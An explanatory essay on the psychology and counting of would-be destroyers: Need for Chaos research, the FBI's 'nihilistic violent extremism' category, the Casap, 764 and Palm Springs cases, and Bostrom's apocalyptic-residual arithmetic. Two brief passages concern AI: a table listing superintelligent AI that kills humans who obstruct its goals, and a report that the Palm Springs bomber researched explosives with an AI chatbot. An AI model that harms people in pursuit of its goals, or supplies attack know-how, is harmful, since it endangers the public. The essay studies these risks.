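The standard deviation on this scale was 0.22 in the first survey, so a person one standard deviation above the average scored 0.39, or about 3.3 out of 7, and still disagreed with the statements on balance. Much of the effect therefore comes from comparing people who firmly reject chaos with people who mildly reject it.

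More surprisingly, people with a high Need for Chaos were more willing to share rumours about both parties, including the one they supported, whereas people usually like rumours that hurt the other side. In another survey, Petersen and colleagues asked people why they would pass on a particular rumour. Among those with the lowest Need for Chaos scores, the reasons Democrats and Republicans gave were about 35 points apart, because each group wanted to damage the other. The gap disappeared among those with the highest scores, who wanted to turn people against both parties and felt that their own had abandoned them.

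High scorers were more likely to say they would share a rumour to mobilise people against groups they disliked. They were also more likely, by about the same amount, to say they would share one because their friends would find it amusing. They were slightly less likely to choose a rumour because it seemed true. The scale apparently measures some of the thrill-seeking found among swatters, along with anger at the political system.

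### Chaos as a route to status

Petersen and colleagues don't believe that high scorers want destruction for its own sake. In their theory, people can gain status through prestige, when others respect their skill, or through dominance, when others fear them. Those who seek dominance often support the existing hierarchy, but the theory is that some turn against it when they feel it has shut them out.

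People who want society to collapse could benefit from destruction. Others may treat them more carefully, because someone who seems ready to wreck things is dangerous to provoke. People who are good at fighting also do better when there is more of it, so they gain by stirring up conflict even if they can't control the outcome.

One of the surveys tested part of this theory by asking respondents how willing they were to take risks for status, how lonely they were, and where they would place themselves on a ten-step social ladder. Need for Chaos was higher among people who were lonelier or more willing to take risks for status, and lower among those who placed themselves near the top of the ladder. But among people who felt no loneliness, or who placed themselves at the top, willingness to take risks for status was not linked to wanting chaos.

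Another survey, of 1,006 white and 1,157 Black Americans, compared how well different kinds of grievance predicted Need for Chaos. The best predictor was a feeling that one's own deserved place in society was being taken away. Being held back from rising was a weaker predictor, and losses suffered by one's group went with a slightly lower Need for Chaos after adjusting for personal grievances. Average scores ranged from 0.22 for white women to 0.30 for Black men. White men averaged 0.25, but their scores were more closely tied to worries about status than any other group's.

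Petersen and colleagues conclude that these people want respect they think they personally deserve, and are not "idealists seeking to tear down the established order" for everyone's benefit. On this account, chaos is a way to gain status, either as recognition from other people or as power in whatever replaces the old order. The Need for Chaos is therefore poor evidence that many people want collapse without expecting to gain from it.

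The surveys are better evidence of who scores high than of what those people hope to gain. Anger alone might make a lonely person who craves status want institutions to burn, even if they don't expect to rise afterwards. To distinguish anger from hope of gaining status, researchers could ask people how they expect to fare after a collapse, or check whether the wish fades when someone gains standing in an ordinary way, such as getting a good job. The original definition has a similar ambiguity. It includes "a new beginning", but a person can agree with the statement about destroying beautiful things without wanting one.

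### From sharing rumours to violence

Other political scientists have repeated part of this work, with mixed results. In December 2018, Christina Farhart, Erin Fitz, Joanne Miller and Kyle Saunders surveyed 3,336 Americans about six conspiracy theories. They used an eight-item version of the scale, which includes the statement "I need chaos around me – it is too boring if nothing is going on". Dolan (2023) reported their findings in *The “need for chaos” is linked to the sharing of conspiracy theories*.

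People with a higher Need for Chaos were more willing to share all six theories, as Petersen and colleagues would have expected. But the strongest predictor of willingness to share a theory was believing it. Party and ideology had no reliable effect. People who felt their side was losing in politics were less willing to share than those who felt it was winning, which fits poorly with the idea that political losers spread these stories to raise the alarm. Farhart and colleagues couldn't determine cause and effect from a single survey.

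The two sets of results are compatible. Most people who share a conspiracy theory may do so because they believe it, while a smaller number share it partly to cause trouble. The wish for chaos would then be one of several influences, even on something as easy as sharing a post.

These findings may not apply to violence, mainly because sharing a rumour is so easy. It takes a few seconds and carries almost no risk, so c and q·S in the economic model are close to zero, and even a weak desire for disorder could be enough to make someone share. A person who plans an attack may give up months, or even the rest, of their life. The surveys also measured what people said they might share, and people who like to provoke others may have given shocking answers for that reason.

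Petersen and colleagues tried to address this problem in one survey by dropping everyone who admitted to ever giving joke answers and everyone who gave identical ratings to four very different politicians. That survey produced the smallest effect on sharing, 4 points. This may be a coincidence, because the surveys used different rumours and a different survey produced the weakest effect on belief.

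People with a high Need for Chaos more often said they would be willing to use violence for a political cause. They also played more aggressively in a game for real money, in which a player can gain by refusing to back down but both players lose if neither backs down. These findings make a link between Need for Chaos and violence more plausible, but saying they would use violence and being stubborn in a game are both very different from hurting someone.

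*The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that tracks extremism, covers about 73 incidents. If 1% of American adults had a very high Need for Chaos, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would be more than 2.5 million people. Even if a different one of them had been behind each incident, fewer than one in 30,000 would have been involved. The Need for Chaos scale may help to explain why angry rumours spread, but it would be almost useless for identifying attackers.

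### The FBI's new category

In the spring of 2025, the FBI began using a new term in court documents, "nihilistic violent extremism" (NVE). It applies to people who commit crimes to advance a political, social or religious goal. That goal must stem "primarily from a hatred of society at large" and from a wish to make society collapse by spreading "indiscriminate chaos, destruction, and social instability".

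The requirement for a goal is odd because nihilism usually means the belief that nothing has any value or purpose, and a person who believed that would have no political, social or religious goals to pursue. Clifford (2026), a threat analyst at the security company Recorded Future, calls the term an oxymoron in *‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’ Isn’t a Thing* and adds that most historical nihilists stayed out of politics. The Russian revolutionaries who killed Tsar Alexander II in 1881, the usual counterexample, were anarchists whom opponents of the nihilist movement mislabelled as nihilists.

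The requirement probably exists because the FBI treats NVE as a branch of domestic violent extremism, which covers people who use unlawful force "to further political or social goals, wholly or in part". A suspect with no such goal wouldn't fall under that broader category, however much they hated society.

The definition can be read consistently if collapse itself counts as the goal. Wanting to bring down a country's institutions is political in the ordinary sense, even if the person has no idea what should replace them. Someone who hated everybody and hoped to ruin everything would then meet every requirement, and the category would cover exactly the people who want collapse for its own sake. "Nihilistic" would still be the wrong word for them, because they want something very badly.

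But the FBI uses the category more broadly. According to Clifford, officials have applied it to neo-Nazis, extortionists, hackers, swatters, people who trade in images of child abuse, and mass shooters. Clifford argues that these people have little in common except the online spaces where they meet.

Steven Rai and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) make more exact objections in Just Security's *Setting the Record Straight on Nihilistic Violence*. They think the requirement for a political goal leaves out people who kill for notoriety or from a private wish to do harm. They also think the rest of the definition covers too many others. White supremacists hate society for being multicultural and jihadists hate it for tolerating other religions, so hatred of society doesn't set anyone apart. A wish for collapse doesn't either, because many extremist movements have adopted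 accelerationism, the belief that violence should hasten the fall of the present order so that a new one can replace it.

An accelerationist wants collapse as a means to another goal. The word "primarily" in the FBI's definition could exclude a neo-Nazi accelerationist, whose goals derive mainly from racism. In practice, investigators would have to work out which of a suspect's hatreds was the main one.

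### The argument over the label

Jacob Ware, who studies terrorism, argues in Just Security's *Nihilistic Violent Extremism* that the category fills a gap. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, was already telling Congress in 2021 about cases that were "more about the violence than the ideology". A preliminary review by researchers in Nebraska found more than two dozen federal arrests from the previous few years that would have fitted the new definition. Investigators will find it harder to notice that such cases are related if different offices use different words for them.

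Britain has had the same difficulty. In July 2024 a 17-year-old stabbed young girls at a dance class in Southport, apparently only out of a lust for violence. Prevent, the government's programme for preventing terrorism, has a separate category for vulnerable people with no ideology, which was its largest category in the year to March 2024.

Ware also cites Simon Purdue, another researcher, who warns that nihilism makes attackers more dangerous because it wears away their instinct for self-preservation. If that is right, threats of punishment would have little effect on them. But Purdue's point applies to anyone who feels they have nothing to live for, including many people with firm political beliefs. Investigators therefore have reason to find out whether a suspect is suicidal, whatever else the suspect believes.

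The journalist Ken Klippenstein, who first reported the new term, suspected a political motive. His *Trump Agencies Fight War on Nihilism* calls it a euphemism that lets the Trump administration shift attention away from white nationalist violence. Ware thinks this is overstated, because the cases had been building up for years, but also worries that officials could misuse such a broad term. The FBI has so far kept its older categories, and in November 2026 it still listed racially motivated extremists alongside NVE among the main domestic threats.

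Rai and colleagues accept that the violence is real but want to define it differently, as "nihilistic violence", which needs no political goal. They linked at least eight incidents of mass violence in the United States in 2024 to it. Those incidents killed twice as many people as attacks by ideological extremists did. In one example, a 15-year-old girl shot several people at a school in Wisconsin that December, killing two, and then killed herself. She had written that humanity was "filth", but she gave personal rather than political reasons for the attack. In another, a 16-year-old boy in Finland livestreamed himself stabbing girls at his school. According to a manifesto attributed to him, he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting".

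This fits the evidence better than the FBI's definition, though it still combines people who want different things. The girl in Wisconsin appears to have hated people in general, while the boy in Finland seems to have wanted excitement and importance. Neither is known to have wanted society to collapse. A threat modeller would have to treat them differently, because an attacker who wants recognition needs an audience, while one who wants to do harm may not care whether anybody is watching.

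Clifford would abandon the category of nihilistic violent extremism (NVE) and sort the groups one at a time, using labels that already exist. People may apply a catch-all term before they have looked at the evidence. After two attackers shot people at the Islamic Center of San Diego in May 2026, CBS News described them as motivated by NVE. Both attackers called themselves neo-Nazi accelerationists, and nihilism appears once in the 75 pages of their apparent manifesto, as something to fight against.

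### Nikita Casap

The second case in which the FBI used the term was that of Nikita Casap, and it is a good test of the term. On 11 February 2025 Casap, aged 17, shot dead his mother, Tatiana Casap, and his stepfather, Donald Mayer, at their home in Waukesha, Wisconsin. He lived with the bodies for nearly two weeks, then drove west in their car until police arrested him in Kansas. On 5 March 2026 a judge sentenced him to life in prison with no chance of release (Court TV, *Judge shows no mercy for Nikita Casap at sentencing for parents’ murders*, 2026).

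The FBI believed that the killings were a first step towards an attack on President Trump. According to a search warrant quoted in FOX6's *Waukesha homicides*, Casap had at least partly paid for a drone and explosives to use in the attack, and seemed to have killed his parents to "obtain the financial means and autonomy necessary" to carry it out. Investigators found a manifesto that described removing the president as "guaranteed to bring in some chaos", along with material about the Order of Nine Angles, an occult group with neo-Nazi beliefs.

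The manifesto's writer presents collapse as a means to the survival of the white race, though the line about chaos looks like a wish for disorder when read out of context. In a passage published by The Daily Wire, he claims that Jews control every white country and are destroying the white race. For that race to survive, he argues, "it is necessary to accelerate the collapse of the countries". Casap also chose a highly specific target.

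According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the FBI nevertheless connected Casap with nihilistic violent extremism (NVE), which it distinguishes from violence with ordinary political aims. Even Ware, who defends the category, thinks Casap's wish to save the white race probably belonged under racially motivated extremism. The ISD analysts agree and say the definition hides the racism.

The label matters to investigators. One who believed that Casap simply hated society might look for a loner with no particular target and overlook the white supremacist movement behind him. Casap had been in touch with people abroad who encouraged him.

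His willingness to accept ruin is harder to judge. A classmate told police that he had talked of wanting to die by suicide. But he also asked a Russian-speaking contact whether he could go to Ukraine and "live a normal life" there, even after people found out what he had done. This escape plan suggests that he didn't expect to be ruined. He may have felt differently on different days, or seen suicide as a fallback if the plan failed.

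His guilty plea covered only the two murders. Prosecutors dropped the other state charges, and the Justice Department agreed not to use evidence in a federal case against him if he told the FBI the truth, so no court has tested the account of his wider plans. In court he said he had become obsessed with hateful thoughts and feelings, which would fit either a white supremacist or someone who hated everybody.

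### The 764 network

The network 764, which the FBI connects with NVE more often than any other, has a less clear political aim than Casap had. A 15-year-old in Texas founded it in 2020 and named it after part of his postcode. Its members befriend vulnerable young people online, mostly girls, then threaten and blackmail them into harming themselves, harming animals or performing sexual acts on camera. They share the recordings, which raise their standing in the network and give them more power over their victims.

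Kyle Spitze of Tennessee received the longest federal sentence so far for anyone associated with 764. On 19 August 2026 a judge sentenced him to 77 years in prison, according to ABC News' *'Most prolific' member of online extremist network 764 sentenced to 77 years* (2026). Spitze, who was 27, had claimed online to have groomed more than 2,600 victims. Prosecutors said two of his victims had taken their own lives.

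The details of the case suggest two motives, satisfaction from harm and a desire for credit. Prosecutors described a sadist who had made a sport of tormenting teenage girls. He also coerced a 12-year-old into filming an act of cruelty to an animal that spelled out his online name, then promoted the video on his social media accounts. The figure of 2,600 victims may itself be a boast. Nothing in the prosecutors' account of his crimes suggests that he was trying to bring down the United States.

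Officials describe the network's purpose in much grander terms. John Eisenberg, the assistant attorney general for national security, said such groups seek "nothing less than the destruction of our society", according to the Miami Herald. When the Justice Department announced the arrest of two alleged leaders in April 2025, it said the network had accelerationist goals, including the downfall of the current world order. Perhaps some leaders do want this but most followers don't.

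The FBI's Boston office said in February 2026 that NVE motivates most of the people it investigates in these networks, but that others act for sexual gratification, status or a sense of belonging. Clifford disputes that NVE motivates most of them. He sees at best limited evidence that members of 764 have any political aim or act out of hatred for society as a whole, and thinks they should count as extortionists and child abusers, however many extremist symbols they use. Members of No Lives Matter, another group the FBI classes as NVE, seem to agree that 764 lacks a cause. In 2024 the group publicly disowned 764 for straying from neo-Nazi accelerationism and being too interested in paedophilia and the occult.

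The chaos-seekers that Petersen and colleagues describe hope to gain status when the existing order falls, but a member of 764 can gain it in an evening by posting a recording to a few hundred people. That member needs the internet, the phone network and the victim's school to keep working as usual, so may talk of collapse mainly to look frightening.

Clifford has seen people tied to the network bragging that the government now ranks them as a terrorist threat alongside the Islamic State. If members want notoriety, the label has given them some. It may also bring badly needed investigators and money to the fight against this crime. The FBI has set up a unit that combines specialists in terrorism and in crimes against children.

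Prosecutors don't need the label in court. *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025), from NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, notes that the two alleged leaders of 764 were charged with running an international child-exploitation enterprise. A prosecutor can prove that charge without showing that anyone hated society. Canada has listed 764 as a terrorist entity, which gives its authorities extra powers. The United States has no equivalent listing, and NCITE's researchers say this limits the charges available there.

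### How many cases there are

The FBI has published rising, self-reported figures on its investigations. In September 2025 its director, Kash Patel, told senators that the bureau had 1,700 domestic terrorism investigations and that "a large chunk" of them involved NVE (Phillips, 2025, *FBI’s Patel confirms 1,700 domestic terrorism cases being investigated*). In December it reported more than 350 investigations connected to 764 and similar groups. By August 2026 it claimed more than 450 open cases tied to NVE, nearly twice as many as a year earlier.

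The FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, told a House committee on 18 November 2026 that the bureau had more than 1,474 pending NVE cases, up about 85% during the year, according to IANS's *US* (2026), a news agency report.

These figures can't all measure the same thing. An 85% rise to 1,474 implies a starting point of about 800, more than double the figure from December 2025. The total would also have had to triple between August and November. The smaller figures may cover only 764 and networks like it, while the larger one covers everything that the FBI now labels NVE. Officials have also been inconsistent about whether they are counting investigations or people. The Justice Department has used 450 as the number of individual subjects, and one investigation can have several.

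The claims about growth have a similar problem. In 2025 the FBI reported that NVE arrests had risen by almost 500% in a year, while Patel put the rise in arrests related to 764 at 20%. The Washington Examiner's *FBI sees dramatic rise in ‘nihilistic violent extremism’ arrests this year* gives both figures and adds that most of the cases involved 764. If most of them did, a 20% rise in 764 arrests is too small to be consistent with a rise of almost 500% overall.

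The increase is probably partly real, given how many victims have come forward in several countries, but some of it must come from the category being new. The FBI had no NVE cases before 2025 because it had no such label, and agents told to look for something will find more of it, including in old files they had put under another heading.

Investigators in a pending case may also not yet know why the suspect acted. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue could not establish a clear motive in around half of the incidents in its 2025 review, although those incidents showed signs of a possible link to extremism or online radicalisation. Using the FBI's total to estimate how many people want society to collapse therefore means counting many suspects whose motives nobody has yet established.

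## People who would destroy everyone

People who want society to collapse usually expect some people to survive, often including themselves. Far fewer have wanted omnicide, the killing of all human beings.

Omnicide would remove most of the rewards that tempt other attackers. Money would be worthless, there would be nobody to rule, and an attacker who craved fame would have no audience. In *Existential Terrorism*, a study of whether terrorists could end humanity, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) asked, "If every human is dead, who would hear the message?" and suggested God, nature or aliens. In the extended formula, the main reward left is H, the satisfaction from harm. Because the attacker would die too and never enjoy the result, H has to stand for how much the person wants it beforehand.

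Very few people want to destroy everyone, so a planner might reasonably ignore them. The best-known argument for planning against them depends more on how many people there are in the world than on how badly anyone wants to do it.

### Bostrom's argument

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Luckily, a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In Bostrom's thought experiment, "easy nukes", Szilard instead discovers that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery.

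Szilard could try to keep this secret, but other physicists would soon discover it too. If the government closed every physics department, people would wonder why. Some students would work out the answer, and a few of them would tell their friends to show off. Nobody could confiscate all the glass and batteries in the world. Bostrom expects that people would soon be destroying cities, some for revenge or ransom and others just to "see what would happen".

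The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. People vary so much that, in a large enough population, somebody will choose almost any action, however cruel or self-defeating.
2. A future technology may put mass destruction within reach of a great many people.
3. Governments can't watch everyone closely enough to stop every attempt.

If all three are true, some people able to cause mass destruction will also be willing to, and disaster is very likely. Bostrom calls the willing people the "apocalyptic residual", those who "would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves". He counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15% of the world's population dies, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade.

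The name "apocalyptic residual" is a little misleading, because many of its members wouldn't want an apocalypse. Bostrom includes extortionists and people who are merely curious. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, ruining civilisation would take hundreds of attackers, each destroying one city, but they wouldn't have to agree on anything or even know about each other. His argument therefore works even if hardly anyone wants to kill everyone.

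A technology that does more damage per use can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one small, bulky nuclear bomb, terrorism would become much more dangerous, but Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend that year making a disease that kills billions after a single release, only one team in the world would have to succeed, and he would expect civilisation to last a few years at most.

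Bostrom doesn't claim that any such technology exists. He calls the question open, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that nobody will ever invent one. The economist Robin Hanson was more sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that many people in the technology world believe individuals are gaining the ability to do more damage, but that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, germs, computer hacking or anything else. He quoted Anders Sandberg, a researcher who had studied the lethality of weapons through history and found no strong trend in the damage that small groups can do; the heaviest weapons need large support teams.

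This is good evidence against the idea that the danger has been rising steadily. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom, who worries about a single discovery that breaks with the past. Past trends may not predict such a discovery, just as a chart of explosions up to 1944 wouldn't have predicted the Hiroshima bomb.

### The arithmetic of the doomsday button

The philosopher Émile Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, gave an example of how small risks add up. Imagine a world of 10 billion people, of whom only 500 have a button that would destroy everything. Each of the 500 has a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The chance that nobody presses it in a decade is 0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times, or about 0.7%, so disaster within the decade is more than 99% likely.

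In general, if n people each have a probability p of acting, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Torres's example is about accidents, but the formula also works for deliberate acts, with p as the chance that a randomly chosen person belongs to the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million does.

| Cause | People with a button | Chance for each | Chance of disaster |
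|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 500 | 1% | 99.3% |
| Accident | 500 | 0.1% | 39% |
| Accident | 69 | 1% | 50% |
| Deliberate | 500 | 1 in a million | 0.05% |
| Deliberate | 1 million | 1 in a million | 63% |
| Deliberate | 3 million | 1 in a million | 95% |

With 500 buttons, accidents are by far the bigger danger, and Torres argues that this could be true of real technologies too. But the result depends heavily on the 1%, which is invented. If the owners were ten times more careful, they would more likely than not survive the decade.

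Deliberate acts become likely only when around a million people have access. Their risk also accumulates differently from that of accidents. Even a careful person can have an accident in any decade, so that risk recurs. But someone who has no wish to destroy the world this year will probably not want to next year either, so if the same 500 people kept their buttons, most of the deliberate risk would come from the few who changed their minds.

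The formula also assumes that the chances are independent, meaning that knowing how one person behaves doesn't help you predict how anyone else will. Suppose instead that all 500 buttons have the same design, which is equally likely to be safe or faulty. If it is faulty, each owner has a 2% risk of an accident. The average risk per person is still 1%, but the chance of disaster drops from 99% to about 50%, because half the time the design is safe and nothing happens. Independence matters as much as the number of people in the warning by the astronomer Martin Rees, quoted by Kallenborn and Ackerman, of "millions of independent fingers on the button of a Doomsday machine".

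A disaster that takes many attacks can be more likely if the attackers don't decide independently. Suppose that civilisation could survive anything short of 300 nuclear explosions, and that on average 100 people would each decide separately to cause one. The total would almost never reach 300, but it might if the first explosion gave others the idea. Bostrom expects this kind of imitation, because after one attack everybody would know that it could be done.

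The deliberate rows in the table also depend on the assumption that the buttons go to people at random. Someone who wanted to destroy the world might work hard to get one. But if using the technology took ten years of training, few people in deep despair would finish. Nobody knows which effect is stronger.

### How rare such people are

Bostrom's one in a million is a guess, but figures on ordinary terrorism offer a rough check. *How big are risks from non-state actors?* (rosehadshar, 2022) uses the Global Terrorism Database to count about 10,600 attacks a year worldwide between 2010 and 2019, or 1.45 per million people. In Western countries the rate was 0.3 per million.

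Northern Irish nationalists had the highest rate in the comparison, at 57 attacks a year per million, while active American environmentalists had a rate of about 0.01. Some of these figures rest on a single survey, and the groups aren't strictly comparable. Even so, attacks were rare in every group, including those defined by their approval of political violence. rosehadshar concluded that people who only talk far outnumber those who act.

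Most of the attacks killed nobody, and groups such as al-Qaeda have political goals they couldn't achieve if everyone died. Attacks meant to kill everyone must therefore be far rarer. If one attack in 10,000 had that aim, there would be about one a year somewhere in the world. Known cases are probably rarer than that, though the database doesn't classify attacks by this aim.

The database gives a much lower figure than one in a million, but the two figures measure different things. The database counts people who made the effort to plan a real attack in a given year, while Bostrom's residual includes anyone who would use an easy method if one existed. Many people who would never build a bomb might press a button on the worst day of their lives. Bostrom's figure also covers people who would destroy a city without wanting humanity to end. The terrorism figures can't show how many people would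 use an easy method, and a survey probably couldn't either.

### Types of attacker and what they aim at

Torres complained that researchers who worry about the end of the world had studied the weapons closely but lumped their potential users together as "terrorists" or "psychopaths". In two articles from 2016, Torres tried to list who might use a doomsday button.

| Type | What they want | Who would be left |
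|---|---|---|
| Negative utilitarians | An end to suffering | Nobody |
| Apocalyptic believers | To destroy a corrupt world and so save it | Usually a chosen few |
| Extreme environmentalists | To save nature, or to end industrial society | Nobody, or people living simply |
| People with private motives | Revenge, or as many deaths as possible | Often unclear |
| Superintelligent AI | Any goal that human beings happen to obstruct | Possibly nobody |

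The longer article, *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016), does not list negative utilitarians as a separate type, and it adds rogue states. States are unlikely to want extinction, but one trying to rule the world might ruin its future.

Torres argued that a person who intends human extinction must want everyone else to die and must also not mind dying. Torres called this combination "true omnicide" and found no notable group that had shown it. Thirty-nine members of Heaven's Gate, an American cult, killed themselves in 1997, believing they would board a spacecraft, but they did not attack anyone else. Other groups hoped for mass killing but expected to survive it.

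Torres thought individuals were more worrying, and argued that the two teenagers who murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999 would plausibly have pressed a doomsday button, since they wanted both to kill and to die. This is doubtful because they had hoped to match the Oklahoma City bombing as a spectacle, which required other people to be alive to see it. Someone can want to kill everyone in a school because the rest of the world will hear about it.

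Later work separated motives from goals. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) distinguished four possible goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off a worldwide war, and causing extinction. People with the same motive can have different goals. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted to bring down industrial society in the name of wild nature, but he wasn't trying to make humanity extinct. Other radical environmentalists have called for human extinction.

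An attacker's goal is more useful than their motive for predicting what they will try. An American group called RISE wanted to kill off humanity and then repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that the group could not have wanted to use any method that left the planet uninhabitable. Torres expected a negative utilitarian to avoid weapons that might leave many people wounded and grieving, and to prefer one that would almost certainly kill everyone.

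### Why ambition has outrun ability

Kallenborn and Ackerman accept Bostrom's first premise. They think it almost certain that, among eight billion people, at least a handful will decide that killing everyone is the answer to their problems. But they rate the chance of terrorists destroying humanity in the near to medium term as extremely low, because people with this ambition have never come close to having the ability.

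An individual would find it especially hard to destroy everyone, because any plausible attack would take a great deal of scientific knowledge and resources, and one person rarely has enough of either. A group might have enough, but all its members would have to go along with the plan. People join ordinary terrorist groups for reasons such as love, family loyalty or excitement, but few would agree to the death of everyone they know for such reasons. The members would need to share a belief that justified it, and people who hold such beliefs are much rarer than lonely people with violent fantasies.

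Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, came closest to having both the belief and the means. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult had to bring about the apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. After Asahara failed to win election to parliament, the cult turned to violence. It tried to acquire chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a device for causing earthquakes. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

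The attack was horrifying, but it fell far short of the world war that Asahara had predicted. Aum Shinrikyo is good evidence that ability lags far behind ambition. It is also evidence that a group can form around such a belief, so the need for a shared belief makes these groups harder to form but doesn't prevent them. This belief was milder than omnicide, because Aum's followers expected to be among the survivors. It may be much harder to recruit people to a plan in which they die as well.

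Kallenborn and Ackerman identified one route that takes less skill, which is to sabotage humanity's defences against some other disaster, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid. Ordinary terrorists could probably manage the sabotage, but it would kill everyone only if a large asteroid were on its way and nobody had time to launch a second mission.

Bostrom could accept nearly all of this, because he describes what would follow if a certain kind of technology appeared, while Kallenborn and Ackerman describe the world without it. They agree that better technology could lower the barriers considerably, and give AI as an example.

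### The Palm Springs bombing

On Saturday 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, aged 25, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. The clinic was closed and no embryos were damaged, according to Scripps News.

Bartkus called himself a pro-mortalist. *Killing for Nothing* (Baumgartner, 2025) explains how this belief grew out of antinatalism and efilism. Antinatalists think it is wrong to have children. Their best-known thinker, the South African philosopher David Benatar, argues that people who are born suffer life's pains, while those who are never born don't miss its pleasures. Efilists apply the same reasoning to every creature that can feel, and conclude that it would be best if all life ended. ("Efil" is "life" spelled backwards.) Pro-mortalists add that death is better sooner than later, and some extend this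 to people who haven't agreed to die.

Gary Mosher, a New Jersey man, invented efilism and promoted it in hundreds of YouTube videos. The Long Beach Post found that Bartkus was a follower, based on his writings and an audio recording. Few people with such views are violent. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which also wants humanity to disappear, rejects violence and coercion.

The researcher Marc-André Argentino explains in Baumgartner's article that efilism is a moral doctrine, because its followers believe they have a duty to end suffering. The FBI, however, said Bartkus had "nihilistic ideations", and some commentators linked the bombing to nihilistic violent extremism.

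This doctrine is relevant to a remark Kallenborn and Ackerman made two years before the bombing, that no terrorist or similar actor had yet explicitly adopted strong negative utilitarianism as a platform. Strong negative utilitarianism holds that the right action is whichever one leaves the least suffering, and they thought it was one of the beliefs that might unite a group around omnicide. The philosopher R. N. Smart had objected to the view in 1958 on the grounds that somebody who held it might feel obliged to destroy the world painlessly.

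Bartkus came close enough to make that remark essentially out of date. Futurism traces pro-mortalism back to negative utilitarianism, and a manifesto thought to be his referred to "sterilizing this planet of the disease we call life". He was also willing to die. Going by his stated beliefs, he met both of Torres's conditions for true omnicide. The remark might still hold on a stricter reading, because one bomber is not a movement and Baumgartner describes the attack as partly a protest against Bartkus's own existence. He may have adopted the philosophy because it dignified an anger he already felt.

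Bartkus's choice of attack also fits the philosophy badly. Torres predicted that someone who wanted to end suffering would look for a weapon that killed everybody at once. Bartkus used a car bomb, which left injured people and a terrified city, and he picked a target that an antinatalist might choose for its symbolism. Perhaps he would have done something far worse if he could, but he may mainly have wanted people to hear his argument. According to The New Republic's *The Dark, Nihilistic Philosophy Behind the IVF Clinic Bombing*, he appears to have posted a half-hour recording explaining himself, which would make little sense if he expected to kill everyone who might listen.

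Bartkus seems not to have acted alone. In June 2025 federal agents arrested Daniel Park, 32, of Washington state, who had allegedly sent him large amounts of a chemical used to make explosives. Park had also stayed at Bartkus's house for two weeks that winter, according to the Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. An FBI official described the two as like-minded equals who had met in online forums. "They don't believe people should exist," he said (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Park died in custody later that month, so the charges never went to trial.

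If the allegations are true, even this fairly crude attack involved two people who shared a belief, as Kallenborn and Ackerman would have expected. But the case also suggests that people with rare beliefs can now find each other more easily. A belief held by one person in a million has about 8,000 believers worldwide. They would once have hardly ever met because they lived in different towns, but now they can all join the same online forum.

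### If AI replaces the helpers

Bartkus also seems to have got information from an AI chatbot. The Justice Department says that records from an AI chat application show him researching explosives three days before Park came to stay. Park allegedly supplied the materials.

A human helper has to share the attacker's belief, or at least not call the police, but an AI system doesn't need to believe in anything. If AI could supply all the skills and labour that an attacker lacked, Kallenborn and Ackerman's point about groups would largely no longer apply, because a lone person wouldn't have to persuade anyone. The remaining obstacles would be the difficulty of the task itself and any safeguards that made the AI refuse.

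For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, the journalist Abi Olvera interviewed people with decades of laboratory experience about why biological attacks are so rare. Only one since the 1980s has killed anybody, the anthrax letters of 2001. Olvera concluded that AI makes some steps of a biological attack easier and cheaper, but that it makes bombs and cyberattacks easier too, so it hasn't yet given attackers much reason to switch to biology. That judgement could date quickly because AI is improving so fast, and Olvera lists robotics and automated laboratories among the developments that might change it.

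Part of the reassurance also doesn't apply to people who want everyone to die. Olvera explains that diseases make bad weapons because an attacker can't aim them or easily protect their own side. Those are serious drawbacks for an army or a separatist group, but not for someone who has no side and wants the harm to spread as far as possible. For that person, the main obstacle is how hard the work is.

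Two experts estimated for Olvera how many Americans could misuse the genetic code of a virus. One arrived at 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and up to three times as many with industry included. The other put the number at 40 to 70. They disagreed about how hard the practical work is and whether anyone would notice it. If one in a million of these people belonged to the apocalyptic residual, the chance that the group contained even one would be about 3% on the highest estimate and less than 0.01% on the lowest. (Misusing a virus is also a long way from killing everybody with it.)

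If AI and laboratory robots allowed a million people to do the same work, the chance would rise to 63%, without anyone becoming more malicious. So the effect of AI depends heavily on whether it mostly helps existing experts work faster or turns many other people into experts, because only the second greatly increases the number of people able to do the work.

### Making the residual smaller

Most proposals for dealing with the apocalyptic residual would limit what its members can do, for example through surveillance or licensing. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggests trying to reduce their number. He argues that the residual's membership can change, because people join it as a result of what happens to them, and some could be persuaded to leave.

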